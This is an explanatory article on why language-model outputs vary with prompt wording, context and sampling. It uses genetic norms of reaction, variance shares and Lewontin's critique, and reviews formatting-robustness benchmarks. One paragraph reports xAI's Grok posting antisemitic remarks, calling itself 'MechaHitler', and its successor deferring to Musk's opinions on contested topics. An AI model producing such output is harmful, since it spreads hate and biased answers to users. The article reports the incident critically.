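# Prompt and context sensitivity as an interaction between a model's weights and its environment

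## Weights, context and chance in a language model's output

Prompt sensitivity is the degree to which a language model's output changes when the prompt changes but the task does not. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by predicting how a given text will continue. The same model can solve a problem laid out one way and fail when it is laid out differently, or state one view in a chat and favour another in an essay. This matters to anyone who tests a model before relying on it, because a test covers one set of circumstances and the model is then used in many others.

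A language model's output depends on its weights and its context, much as a plant's height depends on its genes and its soil. The weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and then determine how the model responds to any input. The context is everything the model receives before it produces its next word. The effect of soil can differ from one strain of plant to the next, so geneticists cannot simply say how much of the height comes from genes and how much from soil. It is similarly hard to separate the effects of a model's weights and context. Chance also affects the output, because most systems pick each word partly at random.

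### A fixed function and a random draw

Call the weights θ and the context c. From these the model computes a probability for every possible next word (strictly, for every token, which is a word or a piece of one). Software then draws one word according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the same computation on the longer text, until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply y, with the words y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, is the product of the steps:

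P(y | θ, c) = P(y₁ | θ, c) × P(y₂ | θ, c, y₁) × P(y₃ | θ, c, y₁, y₂) × …

Training is over by the time anyone uses the model this way, so θ is fixed. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) describes its experiment in these terms, with fixed parameters and a complete context as the mathematical input, for which "prompt" is an informal name. The same θ and c give the same probabilities every time, but the answer drawn from those probabilities can vary. *How to Ask the AI* (2026), a survey of prompting methods, describes the everyday result, which is that several attempts at one prompt can produce different answers. This variation between answers to the same input is called sampling noise.

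A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likelier words. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable word, so repeated runs should give the same output, but in practice some variation remains. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, Horace He and colleagues sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one openly available model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 replies had Feynman born in "Queens, New York" and 8 had "New York City", and the texts diverged from there because every later word depends on the earlier ones. The team traced the variation to the servers, which handle many requests in one batch. The size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds up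 rounded numbers, and a different order gives slightly different sums. After the team rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 replies were identical.

Lowering the temperature is also a poor way to measure a model more accurately. If a model answers a true/false question with a single word and is right 60 percent of the time at ordinary temperature, it will be right every time at temperature 0. This hides its 40 percent error rate, though the weights haven't changed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a test on which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature 0, each chance rounds to 0 or 1, and the variance of the scores between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. Temperature is part of neither the weights nor the context, so a fair comparison holds it constant.

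### What the context contains

The user's message is often a small part of the context. It usually comes after a system prompt, in which the developer or operator sets the model's role and rules. The context may also include documents, worked examples of the task, web search results and, in a longer conversation, the model's own earlier replies. Formatting, such as line breaks, capital letters and the order of the options in a multiple-choice question, is also part of the text from which the model computes its probabilities. Some models work as agents, taking many steps with tools. The software they run in supplies the system prompt, the tools and the loop of steps. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, counts a change in that software as a change of prompt.

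Whether a fault lies in the weights or in the context affects how developers can fix it. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, xAI said the underlying model was not at fault and blamed an outdated instruction that had slipped into the system prompt and led Grok to mirror the tone of the posts around it. Such a fault can be fixed by editing text. When the newer Grok 4 was found to consult Musk's opinions on contested subjects, xAI again changed the system prompt first, but it added that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", as The Decoder (2025) reported, which means altering the weights. The explanation for the antisemitic posts is xAI's own. Even if it is right, the weights contributed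 to the result, because a different model might not have written such posts when given the same instruction.

A model's weights θ stay the same between conversations, but its context does not carry over by default. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default, meaning that it does not keep the conversation and the developer resends all of it with every new message. A newer option, still in beta, stores the conversation's text on Anthropic's servers until five minutes after the last request, but this does not change the weights. Information from an earlier conversation therefore reaches a new one only if somebody puts it into the context. Chatbots that seem to remember a user from last week generally do so by adding saved notes to the context.

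According to Anthropic's guide, developers can write the "assistant" side of earlier exchanges themselves, so a model can receive a conversation history containing replies it never wrote, presented as its own.

For an experimenter the reset is a gift. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that people cannot completely forget their previous thoughts and that a doctor cannot undo a treatment in order to try it again on the same patient. With a language model, a researcher can open a hundred fresh conversations with the same weights and the same context, and each reply will be an independent draw. (Asking a hundred times within one conversation is something else, because after the first answer the context has grown.)

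The weights are harder to isolate in practice than in the notation. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, note that users always interact with the weights through a service that bundles them with default sampling settings and system prompts. An outside researcher who queries a commercial model may therefore know only part of c.

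### The expected score

To compare contexts one needs a number. Choose a behaviour and a rule s that scores any reply for it: 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, say, or a rating of originality from 1 to 5. The expected behaviour score is the average of s over everything the model might reply in one context, with each reply weighted by its probability:

b(θ, c) = Σ P(y | θ, c) · s(y), summed over all replies y

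Many replies earn the same score, since a correct answer can be worded in many ways. *Sample What You Say* (2026) therefore maps each reply to an outcome and adds up the probabilities of all the replies with the same outcome. When the score s is yes or no, b is the probability that a reply shows the behaviour, which *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) calls the elicitation probability of a query.

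Researchers can only estimate b, by averaging the scores of n replies. This average differs from b by a random amount that shrinks as n grows. Miller writes the same idea as an equation in which each observed score is an expected score plus a random part that averages zero.

Differences in the observed scores can come from the weights, when two models given the same context differ in b; from the context, when one model's b differs between two contexts; or from sampling noise, which is the scatter that remains when both are held constant. Haase and colleagues designed their study to separate these sources. They gave 12 models ten versions of one creativity task (think of uses for a plastic bottle) and collected 100 replies for every pairing, 12,000 in all. They criticize much earlier work for taking only one reply per prompt, which leaves readers unable to tell whether a difference came from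 the prompt or from random sampling. The next section, on the comparison with genetics, covers how to divide the total variation into shares and the norm of reaction, the geneticists' term for the values that one genotype takes across environments.

Researchers classify the effect of prompt wording differently. Wang lists prompt formatting, along with the random seed, as a possible source of noise in a model's predictions. Messing's statistical model has separate terms for prompt wording, for repeat noise, and for wordings that suit some models or questions better than others. Wang's grouping makes sense for someone who wants one dependable test score and so needs to average out the effect of wording. When prompt sensitivity is the subject, that grouping would hide the effect of interest, so here every difference in the text counts as a difference in c.

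### One question, two prompts

Suppose a researcher asks a model the same chemistry question 100 times under each of two prompts. Prompt A opens with "Please answer the following question" and prompt B with "I order you to answer the following question". The model answers correctly 62 times under prompt A. How far from 62 must the number of correct answers under prompt B be before chance is no longer a good explanation for the difference?

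Miller gives the standard formulas. The standard error of a proportion p from n samples is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 4.9 percentage points for 62 out of 100. The standard error of the gap between two proportions is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives a z-score. If the two prompts had the same b, the z-score would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about one time in 20.

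| Right under A | Right under B | Gap (points) | Standard error of the gap | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 55 | 7 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| 62 | 48 | 14 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 62 | 31 | 31 | 6.7 | 4.6 |

Two batches from the same prompt often differ by 7 points. A 7-point gap between prompts might still be real, and if it held up over 400 samples per prompt, it would just pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. The 14-point gap is borderline, and chance does not plausibly explain the 31-point gap.

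Suppose the true rates are 62 and 31 percent and the researcher samples one reply per prompt, as many studies have done. The two replies will get the same grade 45 percent of the time, and the worse prompt will get the better grade 12 percent of the time.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, ran almost exactly this experiment with those two openings. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 198 PhD-level science questions, 100 times each per prompt. The two wordings differed by 61 points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. The researchers list the ten largest gaps in each direction and note that they did not correct for the number of questions tested. With 198 questions, chance alone would push about ten past a z-score of 1.96. A strict correction raises that threshold to about 3.7, and 17 of the 20 listed gaps still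 exceed it.

Over the whole set, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right in most of its attempts differed by only 4 points between the wordings, which is within the range of chance. For the smaller GPT-4o mini, the gap was 6.6 points and probably not due to chance. Politeness helped on some questions and hurt on others, and these effects mostly cancelled out in the average. So c has to include the question itself, and a flat average over many questions is weak evidence that b is flat on any one of them.

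The 61-point difference may depend partly on the temperature setting. Meincke and colleagues ran the model at temperature 0, where a small change in the probabilities can change which word ranks first and turn a mostly wrong answer into a mostly right one. At ordinary temperature, the same change might have moved the score by only a few points.

Small samples also tend to miss rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful in one reply out of 10,000, about 99 percent of 100-reply samples will contain no instance of it. Zero cases in 100 replies are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent, and a model in wide use answers far more than 100 requests.

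Sometimes a large change in b is what the user asked for. In *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026), models predicted the survey answers of 100 people from those people's other answers. Rewording the system prompt while still asking for consistent answers made little difference. When the researchers told the models to contradict the earlier answers, agreement with the real people fell below chance. A model whose b never changed with c could not follow instructions, so a change in b is not in itself a defect. The shift in this experiment is fairly clear evidence that the weights make the model follow its system prompt.

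The chemistry question is harder to interpret. The same weights scored 62 percent after "please" and 31 percent after an order, though neither opening changed what the model had to work out. The 62 percent could be the model's real ability and the 31 percent the result of interference, or the weights could have a score in each context with no single figure behind the two. It is therefore unclear what can be learned about the weights when b changes with c.

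## Interaction and heritability, from genes to weights

Geneticists have studied this problem in plants and animals for about a century. They have developed terms for it and argued over what conclusions those terms support. Much of that terminology, and the argument over it, also applies to language models.

### The norm of reaction

An organism's genotype is the set of genes it carries, and its phenotype is any observable trait, such as height or milk yield. The norm of reaction is the curve or table that gives one genotype's phenotype in each environment. Richard Woltereck proposed the idea in 1909. *Classifying Measures of Biological Variation* describes it as a mapping, determined by the genotype, from environmental conditions to trait values.

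The definition fits a language model with hardly any change. When the weights θ are fixed and the context c varies, the expected scores b(θ, c) make up the model's norm of reaction for that behaviour. In the invented chemistry example, 62 percent after "please" and 31 percent after an order are two of these scores.

If two genotypes both have flat curves, the environment makes no difference to the trait. If the curves slope but run parallel, the trait changes with the environment but the gap between the genotypes stays the same, so the effects of genotype and environment add. If the curves are not parallel, the environment affects the two genotypes differently, which geneticists call an interaction. If the curves cross, so that the order of the genotypes reverses, this is a crossover interaction.

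Memorial University's teaching page *Genes, Environment, & The Norm of Reaction* illustrates a crossover with two breeds of cattle. On poor open pasture, breed A always gives more milk fat than breed B. In a feedlot with plenty of food, both breeds improve, and breed B gives slightly more than A. A farmer who compared them only on pasture would buy the wrong breed for the feedlot.

### Heritability as a share of variance

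Suppose a researcher measures a trait in a whole population. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, captures how much the individuals differ. The statistician Ronald Fisher developed the analysis of variance to split this quantity into parts. *Hazards inherent in interdisciplinary behavioral research* lists the usual three, for genotype, environment and their interaction, and a fourth term takes in chance:

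V(P) = V(G) + V(E) + V(G×E) + V(e)

V(P), the variance of the phenotype, has four parts. V(G) is the variance among genotypes after averaging each one's phenotype over all the environments, and V(E) is the variance among environments after averaging over genotypes. V(G×E) is the variation between combinations of genotype and environment that remains after subtracting both average effects, and V(e) covers measurement error and accidents of development. For language models, the four parts come from weights, context, their interaction and sampling noise.

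Broad-sense heritability is V(G) divided by V(P). Breeders also use a narrow-sense version that counts only the part of V(G) that comes from adding up the effects of single gene variants.

Both versions describe a population in a range of environments. When mixed seed grows in a greenhouse with perfectly even soil, nearly all the differences in height are genetic. Heritability falls when the same seed grows across uneven fields, because V(E) is larger. In the cattle example, the heritability of milk fat is close to 1 on the pasture and low in the feedlot, where the breeds overlap and most of the variation is associated with the feed. A field of clones has a heritability of zero for every trait, however much the trait depends on genes. Likewise, a researcher who tests a single model in fifty contexts will always find that the weights account for none of the variation.

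### Rats in three kinds of cage

Cooper and Zubek (1958) gave a classic demonstration in *Effects of enriched and restricted early environments …*, a paper on how rats learn. The study used two strains of rats, one bred for good performance in mazes ("bright") and one for bad performance ("dull"). Some rats of each strain grew up in ordinary, empty group cages, some in group cages full of gadgets, and some in a restricted environment. The researchers then counted the rats' errors on maze problems.

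Cooper and Zubek report that in ordinary cages, the bright rats averaged 117.0 errors and the dull rats 164.0. In the restricted environment, the averages were 169.7 and 169.5. In enriched cages, the dull rats made 8.5 more errors than the bright ones, a difference well within the range of chance. So breeding made a difference of 47 errors in ordinary cages and almost none in the other two environments. Enrichment helped only the dull rats, and restriction set back only the bright ones.

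Applying the variance formula to the four averages from the ordinary and restricted cages attributes 28 percent of the variation to strain, 43 percent to cage and 29 percent to their interaction. With only the ordinary cages included, strain accounts for all of the variation. With only the restricted cages, the two strains' averages differ by just 0.2 errors, so there is almost no variation to divide.

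The study was small, with 9 to 13 rats in each group. The maze problems may also have been too easy to tell able rats apart, or too hard to separate the deprived ones, and either fault would make two different strains look alike. The experiment is decent evidence for an interaction but no evidence for a crossover, because the curves converge and the reversal of 0.2 errors is too small to interpret.

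### IQ in rich and poor families

Researchers can't raise children in controlled environments, so they compare identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half. If identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, researchers using the standard method attribute the difference to genes.

Turkheimer, Haley and colleagues (2003), in *Socioeconomic status modifies heritability of IQ in young children*, applied a version of this method to seven-year-old American twins, many of whom lived near or below the poverty line. Their statistical model let the genetic and environmental shares of variance in IQ change with the family's socioeconomic status. In poor families, the home environment that twins share accounted for 60 percent of the variance and genes for close to none. In affluent families, the result was almost exactly the reverse. Education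 Week (2003) reported heritabilities of 0.10 at the poor end and 0.72 at the affluent end.

Replications have been mixed. *Emergence of a Gene × Socioeconomic Status Interaction* (Tucker-Drob and colleagues, 2011) found the pattern in American children as young as two. But Turkheimer himself wrote in *SES by Heritability Interactions for Intelligence* that the effect seems to replicate in samples from the United States but not in those from other Western countries, most of them European. For years of schooling, a related trait, the pattern may be reversed. The Infinitesimal's *Gene-environment interactions*, a review in a genetics newsletter, cites an analysis of measured DNA in which heritability was about 21 percent in the lowest social group and 11 percent in the highest.

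One guess is that growing up poor differs more from growing up rich in the United States than in Europe. If that is right, the heritability of IQ depends on class much more in the United States than in Europe, and an estimate of it is incomplete without the population it applies to.

### Lewontin's objection

The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the most influential argument against inferring causes from these shares. In 1969 the psychologist Arthur Jensen had argued that IQ was about 80 percent heritable and that the gap in average scores between black and white Americans must therefore reflect genetic differences. The inference fails even if the 80 percent is right. If a farmer sows one bag of mixed seed in two fields, each with even soil but one poorer than the other, height will be highly heritable within each field, but the difference in average height between the fields will be entirely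 due to the soil.

Lewontin (1974, reprinted 2006) criticized the method itself in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*. He began with single cases. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't tell who contributed more by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Genes and environment are like the second pair of men, so it makes no sense to assign a certain number of inches of a person's height to each.

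Statisticians avoid this difficulty by asking about differences across a population instead of about one individual. Lewontin objected that this answers a different question. The formula averages over whichever genotypes and environments are present, in whatever proportions, so the shares change when the proportions do. He called the result a local analysis. Anyone who wants to know what would happen under other conditions needs to study the norm of reaction.

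A trait can have a heritability of 1.0 and still change completely when the environment does, as with inherited disorders of metabolism that doctors can treat. Two genotypes whose curves cross may show almost no interaction in a study if nearly all the environments studied lie on one side of the crossing. This weakens a common argument for leaving interactions out, that earlier studies found them small, because those studies may have covered too narrow a range of environments to detect them.

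Lewontin allowed an exception for parallel curves, where the gap between genotypes is the same in every environment and the mix of environments doesn't matter. But he had some evidence that real curves are not parallel. He redrew 1940s data on how well fruit fly larvae survived at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 °C. A few genotypes did badly at every temperature, but most varied with temperature, and many of the curves crossed.

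Later writers have mostly accepted the warning about intervention and argued about what is left. Freese (2006), commenting on the essay, noted that medical progress changes heritabilities by changing the environment. An effective treatment can lower the heritability of an illness by neutralising the biological differences that cause it, or raise it if inherited traits affect which patients benefit fully.

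Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, agrees that apportioning credit in a single case is senseless. He thinks one can still sensibly ask whether genes or environment cause more of the variation in a population, but that the analysis of variance is the wrong tool for answering that. *The causes of variation in learning and behavior* defends the statistical tradition. A physiologist can show that cholesterol blocks arteries, but finding out how large a part it plays in heart disease among actual people, or how much exercise offsets it, requires studying how people differ.

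Taylor (2006) makes a different criticism in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*. He argues that Lewontin's own examples from farming and genetics blur the line between a statistical effect and a measurable factor. Knowing that one variety outgrows another at a certain site is not enough to identify the gene or soil property responsible. Similarly, the two openings of the chemistry question differ in politeness, length and individual words, and a gap in scores is not enough to identify which of these mattered.

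The defenders are right that variance shares can be useful for description. A company that runs several models on known traffic can reasonably ask whether its results vary more with the model or with the prompt. But Lewontin's objection is decisive against using those shares to predict the effect of a prompt the company has never tried.

### Two models, two contexts

Suppose model A scores 90 in context 1 and 50 in context 2, while model B scores 60 and 80. The contexts might be two system prompts for the same test. For now, we ignore sampling noise.

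If both models and both contexts count equally, the overall average is 70. Each model also averages 70, so the variance due to weights is zero. The contexts average 75 and 65, each 5 points from 70, so the variance due to context is 25. From these averages alone, both models would be expected to score 75 in context 1 and 65 in context 2. Every actual score is 15 points off its prediction, so the variance due to interaction is 225. The total variance is 250, of which weights account for 0 percent, context 10 percent and interaction 90 percent.

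If 90 percent of use instead falls in context 1, model A averages 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 50 = 86 and model B averages 62, each 12 points from the new overall average of 74. The variance for weights is 144. The context averages are still 75 and 65, which are now 1 point above and 9 points below the overall average, so the variance for context is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 81 = 9. The variance for the interaction is 81, and the total is 234.

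| Use in context 1 | Model A's average | Model B's average | Weights | Context | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70 | 70 | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| 90% | 86 | 62 | 62% | 4% | 35% |
| 10% | 54 | 78 | 62% | 4% | 35% |

(The last two rows add up to 101 because of rounding.) The models are the same in every row, but their weights account for none of the variation or most of it, depending on where people use the models. In the last row the shares are the same as in the row above, but model B is now far ahead.

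*Diversity and its causes*, which restates and defends Lewontin's argument, raises the question of which mix of genotypes and environments is the right one. The same question applies to a model's contexts. The mix could be uniform, suited to the researcher's interests, or the one that history has produced. Anyone who takes a plain average over a benchmark's prompts has chosen the uniform mix, perhaps without noticing. A company can weight prompts by its own traffic, but that traffic may be different next year.

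Removing a source of variation need not reduce the variance by that source's share, as Lewontin showed. If it did, settling on a single model in the example would leave the variance at 250, because weights have a share of zero under equal weighting. Instead, the variance rises to 400 if everyone switches to A, which swings by 40 points between contexts, and falls to 100 if everyone switches to B.

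If the scores are percentages of correct answers and a researcher grades single replies as right or wrong, sampling noise makes up 88 percent of the variance at equal weighting and the interaction only about 11 percent. Averaging many replies per combination reduces the noise and raises the other shares. Two studies of the same models can therefore report very different shares for the interaction because one took more replies than the other.

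All of this assumes that every model is used in the same mix of contexts. The equivalent assumption often fails for organisms. As Lewontin noted, organisms whose genotype tolerates heat badly may seek out cooler places, and then genes and environment vary together. Models and contexts also vary together, because companies wrap their own models in their own system prompts and users send each task to the model they think is best at it. If everyone uses A in context 1 and B in context 2, the logs will contain only 90s for A and 80s for B, and nobody could learn from them that B beats A by 30 points in context 2. Finding that out requires a crossed design, in which every model is run in every context.

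### Points, ratios and odds

Whether there is an interaction can depend on the scale used. Suppose a system prompt raises the rate at which one model gives an unwanted answer from 1 to 2 percent, and raises another model's rate from 33 to 50 percent. In percentage points, the second model reacts far more strongly, because its rate rises by 17 points, compared with 1 for the first. As a ratio, the first model reacts more strongly, because its rate doubles while the other's grows by about half.

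A third option is the odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The first model's odds go from 1:99 to 2:98 and the second's from about 1:2 to 1:1. Both roughly double, so there is no interaction on this scale.

Both descriptions are correct, and the choice between them depends on the purpose. Percentage points are more useful for counting harmful answers, since over 10,000 conversations the prompt adds 100 unwanted answers from the first model and 1,700 from the second. Odds are arguably better for studying how the prompt acts on the models. A language model gives each possible next word a numerical score and then converts the scores into probabilities. Adding a fixed amount to one word's score multiplies that word's odds by a fixed factor, whatever the odds were before. A prompt could therefore change the scores in two models by the same amount but change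 their percentages of unwanted answers by very different amounts.

A crossover, where model A scores higher in context 1 and model B scores higher in context 2, remains on any scale that preserves the order of scores. But if the same model leads in both contexts by different margins, the interaction can vanish on another scale. Geneticists have the same problem. The Infinitesimal reports that one method attributed 6 to 14 percent of the variance in body mass index to the interaction between genes and 42 lifestyle measures, depending on the scaling.

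### Why interactions are hard to detect

In *Trade-offs in modeling context dependency in complex trait genetics*, Weine, Smith and colleagues write that interactions between genes and environment are the rule where researchers can control the environment, as in experiments on flies. For complex human traits, however, they note only a few cases in which a statistical model with interactions explains the data better than one that just adds the effects of genes and environment.

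Their explanation is that estimating a gene variant's effect separately for men and women (geneticists count sex as a context here) removes the error of assuming the effect is the same in both, but makes each estimate noisier because it rests on fewer people. Weine and colleagues applied this reasoning to 27 physiological traits and about 9 million variants from the UK Biobank, a large British health database. For most traits, using data from men alone would give a more accurate estimate of the effect in men for at most 0.1 percent of variants. Among variants with strong evidence of an effect in men, however, separate estimates were better for 62 percent of those linked to creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and for all of those linked to testosterone.

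The rule behind these figures is that, when two contexts have equal amounts of data and equal noise, separate estimates are more accurate only if the true difference between the contexts exceeds about 1.4 standard errors of a single context's estimate. Likewise, with 100 replies per prompt, as in the chemistry example, estimating each prompt's score from its own replies alone is more accurate only if the true gap between the two prompts exceeds about 7 points. With one reply per prompt, the gap would have to be nearly 70 points.

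The Infinitesimal considers a trait with 1,000 relevant variants, in which the direct effects of genes explain 20 percent of the variance and interactions explain 2 percent. A study would need about 500,000 people for an even chance of detecting a typical direct effect, and about 5 million for a typical interaction. Researchers have more success when they add up effects across the whole genome. One such analysis found that interactions with eight lifestyle factors accounted for 7.5 percent of the variance in body mass index, on top of 22 percent for genes alone.

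Most of the interactions found this way are cases of amplification, in which one environment strengthens many genetic effects at once. Amplification widens the gaps between people without reordering them by genetic risk. But reordering does occur, as with body mass index, where the genetic effects in younger and older people had a correlation of only 0.56. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same variants mattered in the same proportions.

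Identical twins share their genes and their home, so they also share any interaction between the two, and the usual twin method attributes all of that interaction to genes. Comparing language models with a single prompt has the same flaw. In context 1, model A leads model B by 30 points, and a researcher who tested only that context would attribute the whole lead to the weights.

Still, interactions are far easier to measure in language models than in genetics. With 100 replies per prompt, the gap between two prompts has a standard error of about 7 points for one model, and the difference between two models' gaps has a standard error of about 10. Doubling the number of replies brings that down to about 7. This takes a few hundred more requests, whereas a geneticist would need millions more volunteers.

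### Where the analogy fails

Genes build a body over years, whereas a prompt acts at once and is gone when the conversation ends. In the rat experiment, the cages shaped the animals before they entered the maze, and a rat from a restricted cage could not start again. A prompt corresponds to the maze, while training is a closer match to the cage because it takes time, leaves lasting changes and affects how the model responds to everything afterwards.

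If training is like upbringing, a model's weights are less like a genome than like a grown animal that can be copied exactly and returned to the same state any number of times. In this respect, psychology's long dispute over whether traits or situations explain people's behavior is a closer comparison than heritability.

The second problem is that a set of language models is not a breeding population. Lewontin conceded that the analysis of variance has legitimate uses in genetics, for predicting how fast selection will change a population and for reconstructing how it changed in the past. Both uses depend on parents passing genes to offspring. The weights' share of the variance in Haase and colleagues' creativity task could also have been larger or smaller if they had picked a different 12 models. "Variance share" is a safer term than "heritability" for such a figure.

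Language models also suit the theory better than people do because they can be copied exactly. Lewontin pointed out that nobody can measure a human norm of reaction for a complex trait, because one cannot raise the same genotype in several environments. Plant scientists can come close. For *Plasticity Regulators Modulate Specific Root Traits in Discrete Nitrogen Environments*, researchers grew the same plant lines with high and low nitrogen and estimated how much of the variation in the roots came from the interaction between line and nitrogen. Anyone can run the same kind of experiment on copies of a language model.

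Researchers can't test every context, so they have to choose some and leave out the rest. Temperature runs along a line, so someone who knows how fly larvae fare at 21 and 25.5 °C can make a reasonable guess about 23. Prompts have no such order, and there is no halfway point between a polite request and a command. As Lewontin observed of his formula, the results are also in units of the score, not in units of how much the environment varied. If context accounts for a small share of the variation in scores, the models may be steady, or the researcher's prompts may only have been nearly alike.

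## Changes of format that keep the meaning

A change to a prompt keeps its meaning if the right answer stays the same and the prompt still contains everything needed to find it. Examples are an extra blank line or a misspelling that any reader can understand. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) use this definition, which depends only on the task, in *Brittlebench*. Messing is stricter and counts two prompts as variants of each other only if they share the task, the inserted material, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method. Relabelling the options of a multiple-choice question from A, B, C to 1, 2, 3 meets the first definition but arguably not Messing's, because the model now has to write a different answer.

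If c and c′ differ only in a way that keeps the meaning, one would expect b(θ, c) and b(θ, c′) to be equal for every question. The norm of reaction would be flat across all such contexts. Nothing in the mathematics guarantees this invariance. A misspelt word reaches the model as different tokens, so the weights start from a different input, and the model has to have learned in training that the two inputs mean the same. (Nobody expects invariance when the task itself changes, as from a chat to an essay.)

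### The spread between formats

In the early 2020s, researchers usually reported a model's score for a single prompt format and rarely discussed the choice, assuming it hardly mattered. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, using a program called FormatSpread.

The program breaks a task's original prompt into parts: a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, a slot for the text, and the spacing between fields. A hand-written grammar lists ordinary alternatives for these parts, such as a different separator, a descriptor in capitals, or Roman numerals instead of letters in a list. Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and the same descriptors, ignoring capitalization. The instructions keep their wording, except that they refer to the options by their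 new labels.

Sclar and colleagues sampled ten equivalent formats for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They defined the spread as the best format's accuracy minus the worst format's. Running every format on every question would take a lot of compute, so their algorithm, FormatSpread, tests formats on small batches of questions and returns most often to the ones that look promising. It uses half of its evaluations to search for the best format and half to search for the worst.

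The median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. In a fifth of the tasks, the spread was at least 15 points for every LLaMA-2 model tested. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the median was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56. The problem persisted in larger models, with more worked examples in the prompt, and after extra training in following instructions.

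The 76 points are an extreme, and the median better describes an ordinary task. Sampling more formats can only increase both figures, so Sclar and colleagues call their results a lower bound.

They also found that a format that suits one model may not suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14 percent chance that the other model would lead by at least two points in a different format. In 76 percent of these reversals, both differences were statistically significant.

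Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, proposed a measure of sensitivity that doesn't require correct answers. They altered part of an input several times and calculated the share of answers, including the answer to the original input, that differed from the most common one. If 7 of 10 answers agree, the sensitivity is 0.3. Across models and prompts, sensitivity had a correlation of −0.88 with accuracy, so a prompt that produces consistent answers is probably also a good one. But the altered inputs did not have to keep their meaning, and some of the changed answers may have been correct. The measure also includes sampling noise. When the models always chose the most likely word, sensitivity fell and its correlation with accuracy weakened to −0.55.

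### Fifteen small changes, eight models

Many researchers assumed that bigger models would outgrow this sensitivity. Romanou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested the idea on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two commercial models from 2025, and on six open models from the Llama and Qwen families. They used six multiple-choice benchmarks, covering general knowledge (MMLU), school science (ARC), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), mathematics (MathQA), logic (LogiQA) and graduate-level science (GPQA). They made 15 changes to the prompts, in four groups:

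- word-level changes, such as typos, missing function words, stray spaces, and words split in two or run together
- padding, meaning five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the prompt
- augmentation, meaning an added persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory rephrasing
- paraphrases written by GPT-4o, with new vocabulary, new sentence structure or a free hand

The table gives the accuracy loss in percentage points, averaged over the six benchmarks, when the prompt has no worked examples. Each figure is for the most damaging change in its group, and the last column averages the four groups. The number in an open model's name is its size in billions of weights.

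| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
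| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

Word-level changes hurt every model by a similar amount, but the effect of padding varies widely between models. Adding five quotation marks at each end cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 43 to 22 percent, while GPT-5 lost less than a percentage point.

These are worst cases, which makes the models look more fragile than they usually are. The published losses average, over all 15 changes, 1.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 4.1 for GPT-5 and 4.7 for Llama 3.1 8B. The margins of error are also wide. GPT-5's word-level loss of 9.3 points has a 95 percent interval from 4.1 to 17.2 because it rests on only six benchmarks.

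Paraphrasing the questions made almost no difference to the scores of seven of the eight models. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the models may be robust to rewording, or that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by putting them into the standard prose that language models handle best. Llama 3.1 8B did 2 to 3 points better on the paraphrased questions.

GPT-5 is the exception. It got 74 percent of the original questions right and between 68 and 71 percent under ten quite different changes, including all three paraphrases, the persona and the split words. These drops are so similar that they seem more likely to share one cause than to reflect ten separate weaknesses. The model ran with minimal reasoning, and it scored lower on the original questions than Qwen 3 32B, which is much less capable by most accounts. Its results in the table are therefore weak evidence about GPT-5 in normal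 use.

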